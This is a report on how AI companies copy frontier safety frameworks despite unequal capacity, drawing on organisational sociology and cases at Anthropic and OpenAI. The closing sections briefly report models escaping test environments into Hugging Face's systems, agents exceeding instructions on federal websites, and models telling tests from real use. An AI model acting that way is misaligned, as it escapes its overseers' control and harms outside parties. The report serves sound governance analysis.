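# Copying frontier safety frameworks between AI companies with unequal capacity

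## What frontier safety frameworks promise and how they spread

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company states how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, how it will protect them from theft, and when it will hold them back because its safeguards fall short. The first three, written in 2023 and 2024, were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Nine more companies have followed, including the Korean internet company Naver, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and the American coding start-up Magic.

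The later frameworks are structured much like the earlier ones, but the companies differ greatly in how many people they have to test models, how well they secure those models, and who has the authority to stop a release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's SB 53 now attach duties to these frameworks, so whether the less equipped companies can do what they wrote down has become a practical question.

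### How an if-then rule works

Most frameworks are built around a conditional rule. If a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reproduces OpenAI's rule on biological weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold if it can give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

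To apply such a rule, a company must first draw up a threat model, a plausible route from the AI model's abilities to a catastrophe, and set the threshold at the ability that would make that route possible. It then tests the model and compares the result with the threshold, which usually takes judgement because most thresholds are descriptions, not numbers. Finally, it either builds the safeguard and checks that it works, or waits.

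Small differences in wording change what a threshold covers. OpenAI measures the novice's gain against the tools available in 2021. For the same danger, Amazon counts only help beyond "other publicly available research or tools". If public tools improve every year, Amazon's threshold rises with them while OpenAI's stays the same. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), thresholds for the same danger differ because companies have set them ad hoc and with limited justification.

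The testing step depends on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability so that the result does not understate it. An evaluator who types a few questions into a chat window will see less of that ability than one who retrains the model for the task, gives it tools and lets it try many times. METR mentions Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of more thorough testing. Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, measured how well it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and added a public biology benchmark.

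Safeguards either control how a model is used, through measures such as filters, monitoring and restricted access, or protect its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run without any filter. The usual scale for weight protection comes from the research institute RAND and runs from SL1, enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, enough to withstand the most capable states.

The rule has already taken effect at leading companies. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone build a biological weapon. The companies acted without having to show that a model could do this, because they had tested hard enough to lose confidence that it couldn't. A company with a weaker test would more likely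 have been reassured, and its own rule would then not have required stronger protections.

### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. Anthropic wanted others to be able to adopt it, and describes its aim as risk governance that is "proportional, iterative, and exportable". OpenAI published a beta version of its own policy on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. When sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul later that May, only these three had detailed policies (METR, 2024).

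The Seoul commitments turned a practice of three companies into a general expectation. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory agreed to publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, lists what the framework had to contain: the thresholds at which the company would deem a risk intolerable, the steps it would take to stay below them, and a promise not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep risks below those thresholds. The signatories also agreed to assign "sufficient resources" to their internal accountability and governance, although nobody defined how much was sufficient. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty.

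Naver published its framework on 17 June 2024 and Magic published its own on 2 July. No other company published a first framework for the next seven months. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which dates every version of every framework, then lists seven first versions in fifteen days of February 2025: Meta on the 3rd, G42 on the 6th, Microsoft on the 8th, Amazon on the 9th, xAI (in draft) on the 10th, Cohere on the 11th and NVIDIA on the 17th. The French summit took place that month. The timing suggests that the companies were meeting a deadline, which a company can do without having hired any evaluators.

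METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the texts but not companies' practice, also covered twelve. Zhu counted the same twelve in September 2026, so no company had joined in the year and a half after NVIDIA did. The other eight Seoul signatories have published nothing that METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists as a framework for severe risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that twelve companies published or updated frameworks during 2025, but by Zhu's dates the number is ten, because Magic and Naver did neither that year.

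Companies have kept revising their frameworks. By Zhu's count, Anthropic has issued nine versions, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver two each, while Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA still use their first. Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments and found that 230, or 75%, weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The exact share should be treated with some caution because language models helped classify the changes and no second person checked the results independently, but individual cases are clear. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause training. In April Meta changed the consequence of reaching its "high" threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A company that copied its wording from a leading developer's 2024 policy may now have a stricter written rule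 than that developer does.

Companies kept revising their frameworks through the autumn. In August, *The Next Web* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Meta's framework reached version 2.1 in October under a new title, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework (cited in *The Conscience Fallacy*, 2026). Anthropic's version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still current in early December.

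### What the twelve documents contain

METR's comparison breaks the frameworks into nine common elements. The counts below are METR's, from the versions in force in late 2025. The right-hand column lists the work that each element implies.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it | What carrying it out takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA | Experts who can turn a threat into a level that a test can detect |
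| Model weight security | 11 | Naver | Security staff, hardened systems, limits on employees' own access |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | None | Filters and monitoring, and people to maintain them |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA | Someone with the power to forgo a launch |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI | Someone with the power to stop a training run |
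| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA | Skilled evaluators, computing time and weeks of work |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA | The same evaluators again, for every new model |
| Accountability | 12 | None | Little for a named officer, much more for an outside audit |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None | A meeting and some drafting |

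Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's has four, NVIDIA's five and xAI's six. G42's framework has more elements than that of NVIDIA, one of the richest companies in the world, so the number of elements is a poor guide to a company's resources.

Each of these elements takes a sentence or two to write, but the resources needed to carry them out vary widely. Microsoft originally committed to discuss every six months how to improve its framework. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment whenever a model became notably more capable, measured by a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure of training effort), or whenever six months of further tuning had accumulated. Meeting that commitment takes a standing evaluation team. Monitoring also requires ongoing resources. Constantin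 put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute for as long as the system runs.

Elicitation may be the rarest element partly because of its cost. Cost can't fully explain this, because weight security is also expensive and eleven of the twelve companies promise it. The companies have a commercial reason to protect their weights from theft with or without a framework, but no comparable reason to look for bioweapons knowledge in their own products.

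METR's counts also record only whether an element is present. The xAI framework in the comparison defined its biology threshold as an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions. That rate measures how often the model refuses, but is a poor measure of what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. METR still counts it as a capability threshold, as it does OpenAI's.

### Internal capacity and its visible signs

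Whether a company can carry out its framework depends on its internal capacity, meaning its evaluation staff, security and governance. Outsiders can see only part of each.

Evaluation staff design the tests, run them and judge the results. Some of this work is visible in published test reports, especially in any account of how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities, whether they ran trials with human participants, and which outside testers had access before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades nine companies, has separate indicators for all of these.

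Security is much harder for outsiders to see. None of the index's 37 indicators is specifically about protecting model weights, and a company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences. Outside audits, certificates, job advertisements and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities give some indication, though the clearest evidence, a breach, comes too late.

Governance means the people and procedures that decide whether a model is released. It covers who makes the final decision, whether that person can refuse a launch the chief executive wants, and whether an employee can safely report a broken rule. Evidence comes from company charters, published whistleblowing policies and the accounts of former staff. The leading companies have weaknesses here too. The index's recommendations include removing the power of OpenAI's leadership to override its Safety Advisory Group, and the panel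 found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. A smaller company with weak governance may therefore be missing a standard that no company fully meets.

Neither a company's valuation nor its computing budget measures its internal capacity, though readers often use them because they are easy to look up. A valuation reflects the profits that investors expect. A computing budget shows how much computing a company could use for testing and monitoring, but not how much it does use, since training needs the same chips. A company can therefore be rich and still be small in internal capacity. xAI appears to be an example. It scored 0.65 on the index, whose scale runs to 4.3, below the Chinese developer Z.ai at 0.88, and the index reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Some of that low score may reflect missing information, because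 the index relies on public material and a survey that xAI did not return.

### What would count as evidence

Two frameworks can be similar without either company having copied the other. All the Seoul signatories agreed to the same list of contents, and documents that follow the same list will have a similar structure. Advisers also influence the text. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, said that SaferAI, the risk-management organisation that Campos founded, co-wrote G42's framework. Templates are another possible source of similarity, since METR offers companies help and provides free drafts. But the best-known template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), dates from August 2025, so it may influence revisions but cannot have influenced any of the twelve first versions.

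Unusual wording that no common source required is better evidence of copying, and METR's excerpts contain a possible example. Anthropic's policy describes dangerous cyber ability as "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains, developing complex malware", among other things, and Microsoft's policy refers to "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains or developing complex malware". (A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about.) Two drafting teams are unlikely to have arrived at that phrase separately, but it is less clear who borrowed it. The Anthropic version that METR quotes is from May 2025, three months after Microsoft's, so the direction depends on whether Anthropic's October 2024 policy already contained the phrase. Both companies could also have taken it from a third document. Drafts, or an account from someone who took part, would settle the question.

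A company with a small team may still be keeping its promises. It may have promised little, it may pay outside evaluators to do the testing, or its models may be so far below the thresholds that no safeguards are required yet. Showing that a company broke a promise requires a specific commitment and a record that contradicts it, such as a release without the evaluation the framework required, a missed deadline, or a model that passed a threshold without the required safeguard.

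The hardest case is a company that tests its model weakly, finds nothing and releases it, having followed its rule as written. To show that the rule failed, someone else would have to test the same model more thoroughly and find the capability the company missed. This is getting harder for everyone. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so even a well-staffed evaluation can miss a dangerous capability.

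## Why organisations copy each other's policies, and when the copy is empty

Several AI companies published their first frameworks in February 2025. Sociologists have studied similar bursts of policy adoption since the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and large corporations. They wanted to know why organisations in the same field end up with the same policies, and why a new policy so often leaves daily work unchanged. Almost none of this research is about AI, so it can only supply predictions to check against AI companies.

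### Policies that buy acceptance

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations had so much formal structure (departments, posts, written policies and procedures) if it wasn't directing the work. The usual explanation was that organisations needed this structure to coordinate their work, but field researchers kept finding places where staff broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and got the job done informally.

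Their answer was legitimacy, the general acceptance that an organisation is behaving properly and need not keep justifying itself. Legitimacy brings money, staff and protection from blame, whether or not the structure improves anything. One of their examples is a company that employs economists. Perhaps nobody reads or believes the forecasts, but they reassure investors beforehand, and if the plan fails, managers can show they acted prudently. Such structures are also easy to adopt, because the "building blocks for organizations come to be littered around the societal landscape". An AI company today can get other companies' frameworks, or METR's free template, in an afternoon.

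A policy can interfere with an organisation's work. A general rule may not fit the case at hand, or following it may take more resources than the organisation can spare, and close inspection would document the mismatch. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations respond by decoupling, which means they keep the policy, let daily work depart from it, and avoid collecting data that would expose the gap. Hospitals, in their example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as accreditors and boards often go along with this because they find it easier to accept a credential than to check the work behind it.

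How far an organisation can rely on an empty copy depends on how easily outsiders can judge its product. If customers can inspect the product, the most efficient organisations survive, but otherwise survival depends on keeping outsiders' confidence. A frontier AI company's customers can compare coding models within a day of release, but nobody can observe an attack that a safeguard prevented. Competition therefore puts much more pressure on the company to improve its models than to improve its safety policy.

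The essay is theoretical and contains no data of its own. It is less cynical than its reputation suggests. Meyer and Rowan thought the good faith surrounding an empty structure was "in no way fraudulent", because people committed to the appearance often try hard behind the scenes to make things work.

### Three pressures towards sameness

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, gave the process its usual name, institutional isomorphism, and divided it into three mechanisms. Coercive isomorphism comes from governments and others with power over an organisation, mimetic from imitating organisations that seem successful, and normative from professionals who carry the same training and standards between employers.

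Forty years later, Powell (2023) briefly restated the argument in a lecture with the same title and added conditions. All three mechanisms need a well-structured field, in which organisations know of one another and have settled relations. They also matter most where competition on performance is not intense, because intense competition itself makes organisations alike by eliminating those that perform worse. Competition in AI is intense, but it is mostly over capability and price, so the theory can still apply to safety policies as long as few customers choose a model based on its developer's safety framework.

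The coercive mechanism requires companies to face the same formal or informal regulation. If it explains the spread of frameworks, their contents should converge on what the shared rule requires, and companies outside the rule's reach should not follow. This prediction fails if companies that neither California nor the EU can bind adopt the same elements at the same pace. The Seoul commitments were an early and weak test, because they relied on informal pressure without a penalty, which led only some signatories to act.

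Imitation should be strongest where success is ambiguous or unpredictable, as it is in AI safety, because a company that cannot tell what works will copy whoever looks competent. A company that imitates the leaders should also adopt their later revisions, including those that weaken a commitment. On this point, the record so far is mostly unfavourable to the theory. Five of the twelve companies still use their first versions, even though the leaders have rewritten theirs. Meta did soften its rule on release two months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training, though commercial pressure would explain that equally well. If the five companies did imitate the leaders, they seem to have done so only once.

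Normative isomorphism depends on an active profession or on certification. AI evaluation is becoming a profession, with a small group of people who move between laboratories, nonprofits and government institutes. If these people spread policies between companies, then companies that share advisers or recruit from the same evaluation groups should have more similar frameworks than companies that share only a size or a country. The prediction fails if those ties don't help explain the similarity after accounting for the rules each company is under. G42's framework, written with SaferAI's help, has as many elements as the leaders' frameworks, which fits the prediction, but one case is weak evidence.

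Powell acknowledged in the lecture that coercive isomorphism closely resembles the older idea that organisations obey whoever controls their resources, and that the 1983 article barely covered what happens when the mechanisms push organisations in different directions. He also proposed two further mechanisms, proselytising and convening, which describe METR's advocacy and the Seoul summit better than the original three do. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, argued more broadly that three decades of research on why organisations converge had neglected the cases in which they diverge. A theory tested only on the twelve companies that published frameworks would have the same defect.

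### Not doing it, and doing it to no effect

Decoupling originally meant a gap between policy and practice, as when a company promises to test whether every major model can help with biological weapons and then releases one untested. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a gap between means and ends had become more common and more consequential. In that case, the company runs the promised test, records the result and acts on it, but the danger is no smaller because the test did not measure it. A company that honestly applied xAI's earlier biology threshold, which counted refusals, could have this second kind of gap.

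Bromley and Powell expected that when organisations monitor activities whose link to the goal is unclear, their internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources drift away from the core purpose. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its framework might look like perpetual reform, though a company learning quickly from real tests would also revise often. For a small company, the drift of resources is the most worrying of the three. In a company with four evaluators, one who spends a week documenting a test can't spend that week looking for what the test misses.

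Efforts to close the first gap can widen the second. An auditor can easily confirm that a company ran a named benchmark on a given date, but it is much harder to judge whether skilled people tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability. Rules written for easy checking will therefore favour the benchmark. Relying on the benchmark is tempting for a company with few experts, since it is usually also the cheaper test.

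A gap between policy and practice is also weak evidence of motive. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. It found that companies under identical pressure failed to follow their policies for different reasons. Where outsiders knew much less than the company did, managers faked compliance if they thought it served their interests. Where outsiders wanted incompatible things, the gap emerged without anyone planning it, and its form depended on how far managers agreed about what was being asked of them. A small AI developer usually faces both conditions, because outsiders can't see its tests and its investors want a launch that a cautious government might prefer to delay. Faking and muddling look much the same from outside, but they call for different remedies. Disclosure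 helps with faking, while a company that is muddling needs someone to settle its priorities.

### Taking on the forms of the strong

Most of this research concerned organisations that could have done what they announced. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) studied some that perhaps could not, such as the ministries, courts and schools of poor countries, which foreign donors encourage to adopt the institutions of rich ones. They called the result isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one, and that form hides its failure to perform the same function.

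Mozambique rebuilt its public finance system after its civil war, with new laws and a modern information system. By the donors' criteria, it did better than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. It averaged a B on indicators of what the laws and procedures looked like, but a C on indicators of what officials did with them. Officials said the system required management capacities they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what they needed. In the Solomon Islands, an international mission paid for a modern courthouse that was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

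The same work describes how ambitious reform does harm through premature load bearing. This means giving a young organisation tasks that are too complex and too heavy before it has learned to do simpler ones. The strain undermines the learning that would have made it stronger. The same could happen at an AI company that has three evaluators and promises thorough elicitation for every new model. When a launch date arrives, the company must either miss it or run a quick test and call it thorough. If it chooses the quick test a few times, its staff learn that the test is a formality, which will be hard to undo even after the company hires more people.

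Pritchett and colleagues also estimated how slowly state capability grows. They divided each country's present level by the years since independence and projected that pace forward. The fifteen weakest states would need an average of 672 years to reach Singapore's level. Such estimates become very large when past progress is close to zero, so this one is best read as "hardly any progress". The three case studies were also ones the researchers already knew well, so the evidence shows that mimicry can persist for decades but not how often copying ends that way.

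Copying sometimes works. Countries should copy a vaccine, or the few known tools against hyperinflation, rather than reinvent them. Copying goes wrong where the work consists of many judgements by people on the spot, as in teaching or running a court. Frontier safety frameworks contain both kinds of material. A list of dangers or a public benchmark can be copied directly. Eliciting a model's capabilities and deciding whether to hold back a release depend on judgement, which a company can't acquire by copying another company's text.

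One unpopular remedy is to scale a policy down to what the organisation can carry out, which reformers find professionally unattractive. AI companies face a similar disincentive, because a short framework that a small team could honour would score badly in any comparison that counts the elements in each framework.

### Evidence from chemicals, share buybacks and nuclear power

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the closest precedent for a shared voluntary safety code. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1989 the American industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership. Members promised to follow common codes of practice on pollution and safety. For years no outsider checked compliance, and the association did not expel members for falling short.

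King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using the pollution reports that American plants must file with the government. They followed thousands of chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxic emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to take part, and members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, extended the data to 2001 and found that members' plants polluted 15.9% more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme, while plants in general were cutting pollution by about 4% a year.

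Neither study could assign membership at random, so hidden differences between members and non-members may have affected the results. Both also cover only the years before the association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s. They are still the best evidence that a common code without checks or penalties can shelter the companies that most need to change. The research was possible only because plants had to report emissions whether or not their companies were members, and there is no equivalent public measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

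Share buybacks allow a more direct comparison between what a company announces and what it does. A company's share price usually rises when it announces that it will buy back shares on the open market. The company has no obligation to buy any, but its accounts later show whether it did. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed the buyback programmes of large American corporations over six years. Companies were more likely to leave an announced programme unexecuted when the chief executive was powerful relative to the board, or when they had earlier adopted a different policy for show. They were also more likely to do so when their leaders had ties to other companies that had done it, which suggests that executives learn from one another that an announcement can be enough.

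Most companies carried out the buybacks they announced, though, so a promise is not necessarily empty just because nobody can enforce it. Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs*, examined 450 programmes from the 1980s and found that companies bought, on average, 74% to 82% of the announced shares within three years. A safety framework is more likely to be empty than a buyback, because it earns the company no direct profit and no published account shows whether anyone carried it out.

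The nuclear industry did much better than the chemical industry at overseeing itself. In 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every operator of a commercial reactor belongs. About every two years, a team that includes engineers from other utilities spends weeks at each plant watching people work, then grades the plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives see how they rank against their peers, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s.

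INPO can't take all the credit, because the federal regulator was tightening its rules at the same time and there is no comparison group. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard history of INPO, also describes a case that shows the limits of INPO's influence. INPO's reviewers criticised management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. Pressure from INPO helped to force out the utility's leaders only after the regulator found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant in 1987.

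INPO and Responsible Care both began after a disaster frightened an industry, and both set common standards. INPO added expert inspectors and consequences that executives cared about, and a regulator that could close plants backed it. Nuclear operators also had an unusually strong reason to help weak members, because another accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry. AI companies may come to see themselves as sharing that kind of risk, but they now compete for the same customers, which American nuclear utilities largely did not.

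### Why a copied promise may still be worth having

A company can benefit from copying another's policy even if it can't yet fully carry it out. The simplest benefit is saved effort. A start-up that adopts a published list of dangers doesn't need its own biologist to work out that the list should include help with pathogens, so it can use its limited staff for testing.

The promise may also change the company that makes it. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argued that when companies announce ideals they do not yet meet, employees and critics gain a standard to hold them to, and that companies would learn to promise less if they were held to perfect consistency. They explain how such talk can change a company but do not measure how often it does. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted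 a new budgeting procedure largely for show and hired trained people to keep up the appearance. The recruits believed in the procedure, and as their numbers and influence grew, the agency began to use it in earnest.

When a policy and the work it describes come together after a period apart, researchers call it recoupling. For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Hallett spent two years in an American elementary school where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that had mattered little before. Teachers who had followed their own routines responded with distress and open conflict. An AI company that starts to enforce a dormant framework should expect a similar reaction from the people whose launches it delays.

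The agency Tilcsik studied put its policy into practice because it had people whose job was to do so. Studies with larger samples suggest the same. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) traced the diversity programmes of 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Training and performance reviews did little by themselves to bring women and Black employees into management. Workplaces that made particular people responsible, through dedicated staff or a committee, saw the broadest gains, and the other measures also worked better there. *Decoupling Under Scrutiny* (Brandtner) compared the survey answers of nonprofits in one American metropolitan area with what they wrote on their websites, and found that professionalism and evaluation helped to keep the two consistent.

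Copied policies can mature, but the evidence for this comes from organisations that hired people to do the work, so it gives no reason to expect a framework to improve if it is simply left in place. Outsiders can also do harm by relaxing too soon. Westphal and Zajac's earlier study of executive pay plans, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), found that share prices rose when companies announced the plans, even though many never used them, and that the announcements made other governance reforms less likely.

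### Telling an empty copy from an immature one

An empty framework and an immature one may have identical text when published. The difference appears in what the company does over the following year or two, so checking for the signs in the table takes at least two observations, some months apart.

| Where to look | Suggests an empty copy | Suggests an immature one |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the text | It relies on teams or procedures the company doesn't have | It matches present staff, or marks which parts are not ready |
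| People | Nobody has the work as a main duty, and departures go unfilled | A named person has time and authority, and the company is hiring |
| Test reports | None, or scores with no account of elicitation | Thin at first, more thorough with each model |
| Missed commitments | Silence, or a quiet change to the text | The company admits the lapse and sets a date for repair |
| Outside inspection | The company keeps evaluators out or limits them to finished products | Evaluators get access before release and may publish criticism |
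| Costly decisions | Launches go ahead whatever the tests find | The company has delayed, restricted or changed a release |

A company's admission of a lapse deserves particular weight as evidence that its policy is not empty. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that an organisation that promises reform concedes that its present structure is inadequate. A company that only wants to look responsible has little reason to make that concession.

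Decisions that go against a company's commercial interests, such as delaying a release, are harder to interpret. The lack of any delay means little if the company's models are well below every threshold. The signs also mainly show whether a company is carrying out its policy, so a company that diligently runs a bad test would do well on most of them.

How long to wait depends on what the company promised. Appointing a responsible person takes weeks, while building an evaluation team may take a year or more. The companies that published in February 2025 have had twenty-two months, and Magic and Naver have had almost two and a half years. Both periods are long enough to hire an evaluator and report on a model.

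## What keeping the promises takes at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to act on their frameworks, and their experience shows how much work a company takes on when it adopts a similar one. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The dates and figures they report are probably sound, but their judgements of how well the work went deserve more caution.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

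Anthropic's policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3, which adds stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights. The policy requires this level once a model can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

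Anthropic began work on its ASL-3 safeguards one model earlier, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that model was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved at tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon. Anthropic decided to build the ASL-3 safeguards for its next top model whether or not tests showed that the model needed them, partly because it expected to have to refine the safeguards in use.

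Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on these stand-in tasks, including some on acquiring a virus, and behaved more worryingly when experts probed it. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed differently in kind from any they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, showed only modest gains and stayed at ASL-2.

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it had not established whether the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. It explained that a model's status takes longer to determine the closer the model is to the threshold, and it reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring. It had ruled out the need for ASL-4. Anthropic could release the model despite the uncertainty because the safeguards were ready. A company that started building safeguards only when the uncertainty arose would have to delay the release until they were ready,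 or release the model without them.

Anthropic began its work on protection against misuse by working out how an attacker might use a model. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped, as did a wider group convened by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They concluded that the main danger was repeated help over a long period, not the answer to a single question. Anthropic therefore concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting a model that reliably get past all its protections.

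Anthropic's main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users send and what Claude writes, and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Other systems look for misuse after the fact, and outside researchers can earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and it aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. Most of this work has no end date, so Anthropic has to keep the team in place for as long as the model is on sale.

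Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights. One requires any employee who wants access to the weights to use a physical key, give a reason and get temporary approval from a second person. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though Anthropic described this control as preliminary. Outside auditors who examined the first design suggested important improvements.

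These controls are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but the standard excludes states that single out Anthropic and insiders who have access to the systems that process the weights. The standard comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, so Anthropic was measuring itself against a text it had finished revising less than three weeks earlier.

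The standard also included an estimate that 5% to 10% of employees would need to work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2% in May 2025, near the bottom of that range, even though its count included "security-adjacent" roles.

### Who can say no

Anthropic did not say in the main text of its account who approved the release of Opus 4. Its policy has a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named executive who is responsible for making sure the company follows it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in October 2024. A co-founder has the standing to stop a launch but is hardly independent of the company. That month Anthropic also acknowledged problems in how it had carried out its evaluations, said those problems had posed minimal risk, and began hiring someone to coordinate the policy day to day.

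Anthropic has tried to supply some of that independence through review. For its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR to criticise its argument that Opus 4 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' wishes. It published both reviews. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finished the report on 26 October, five months after the model's release. A review on that timetable comes too late to affect the release it examines, though it can improve the next decision.

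OpenAI divides the authority differently. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reads two reports on each model that reaches a threshold, one on what the model can do and one on whether the safeguards are adequate. The group recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection, but it has no veto because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also gives the board's Safety and Security Committee an oversight role.

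A start-up with thirty employees could quickly appoint an officer and an advisory group, but the people qualified to judge the model would probably also be the ones who built it and need it to sell.

A larger company can reassign many staff quickly. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams after its models reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. The newspaper gave no source for the number, so it is less reliable than the 5.2%. If it is roughly right, Anthropic reassigned more engineers in response to one set of incidents than many start-ups employ.

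### What OpenAI's pause involved

OpenAI had problems with its models in the summer before its autumn pause. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, describes how the company let some employees use a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's evaluations had missed, so the company suspended access and built new tests. In a separate incident that month, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

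OpenAI then put its largest planned run on hold and, for two weeks, stopped some training of models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says meeting the company's new security standards caused "great cost and delays". Staff had to review research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely restart. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, in September Astra became the first model the company placed at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels.

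OpenAI's autumn pause in training and evaluating its most capable models came after a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) gives OpenAI's dates for the pause as 20 September to 1 October. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) puts the decision on 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. The dates may differ because OpenAI stopped the work in stages.

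While the pause was still in force, OpenAI also delayed a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A costly decision like this counts in a company's favour under the test for telling an empty framework from an immature one.

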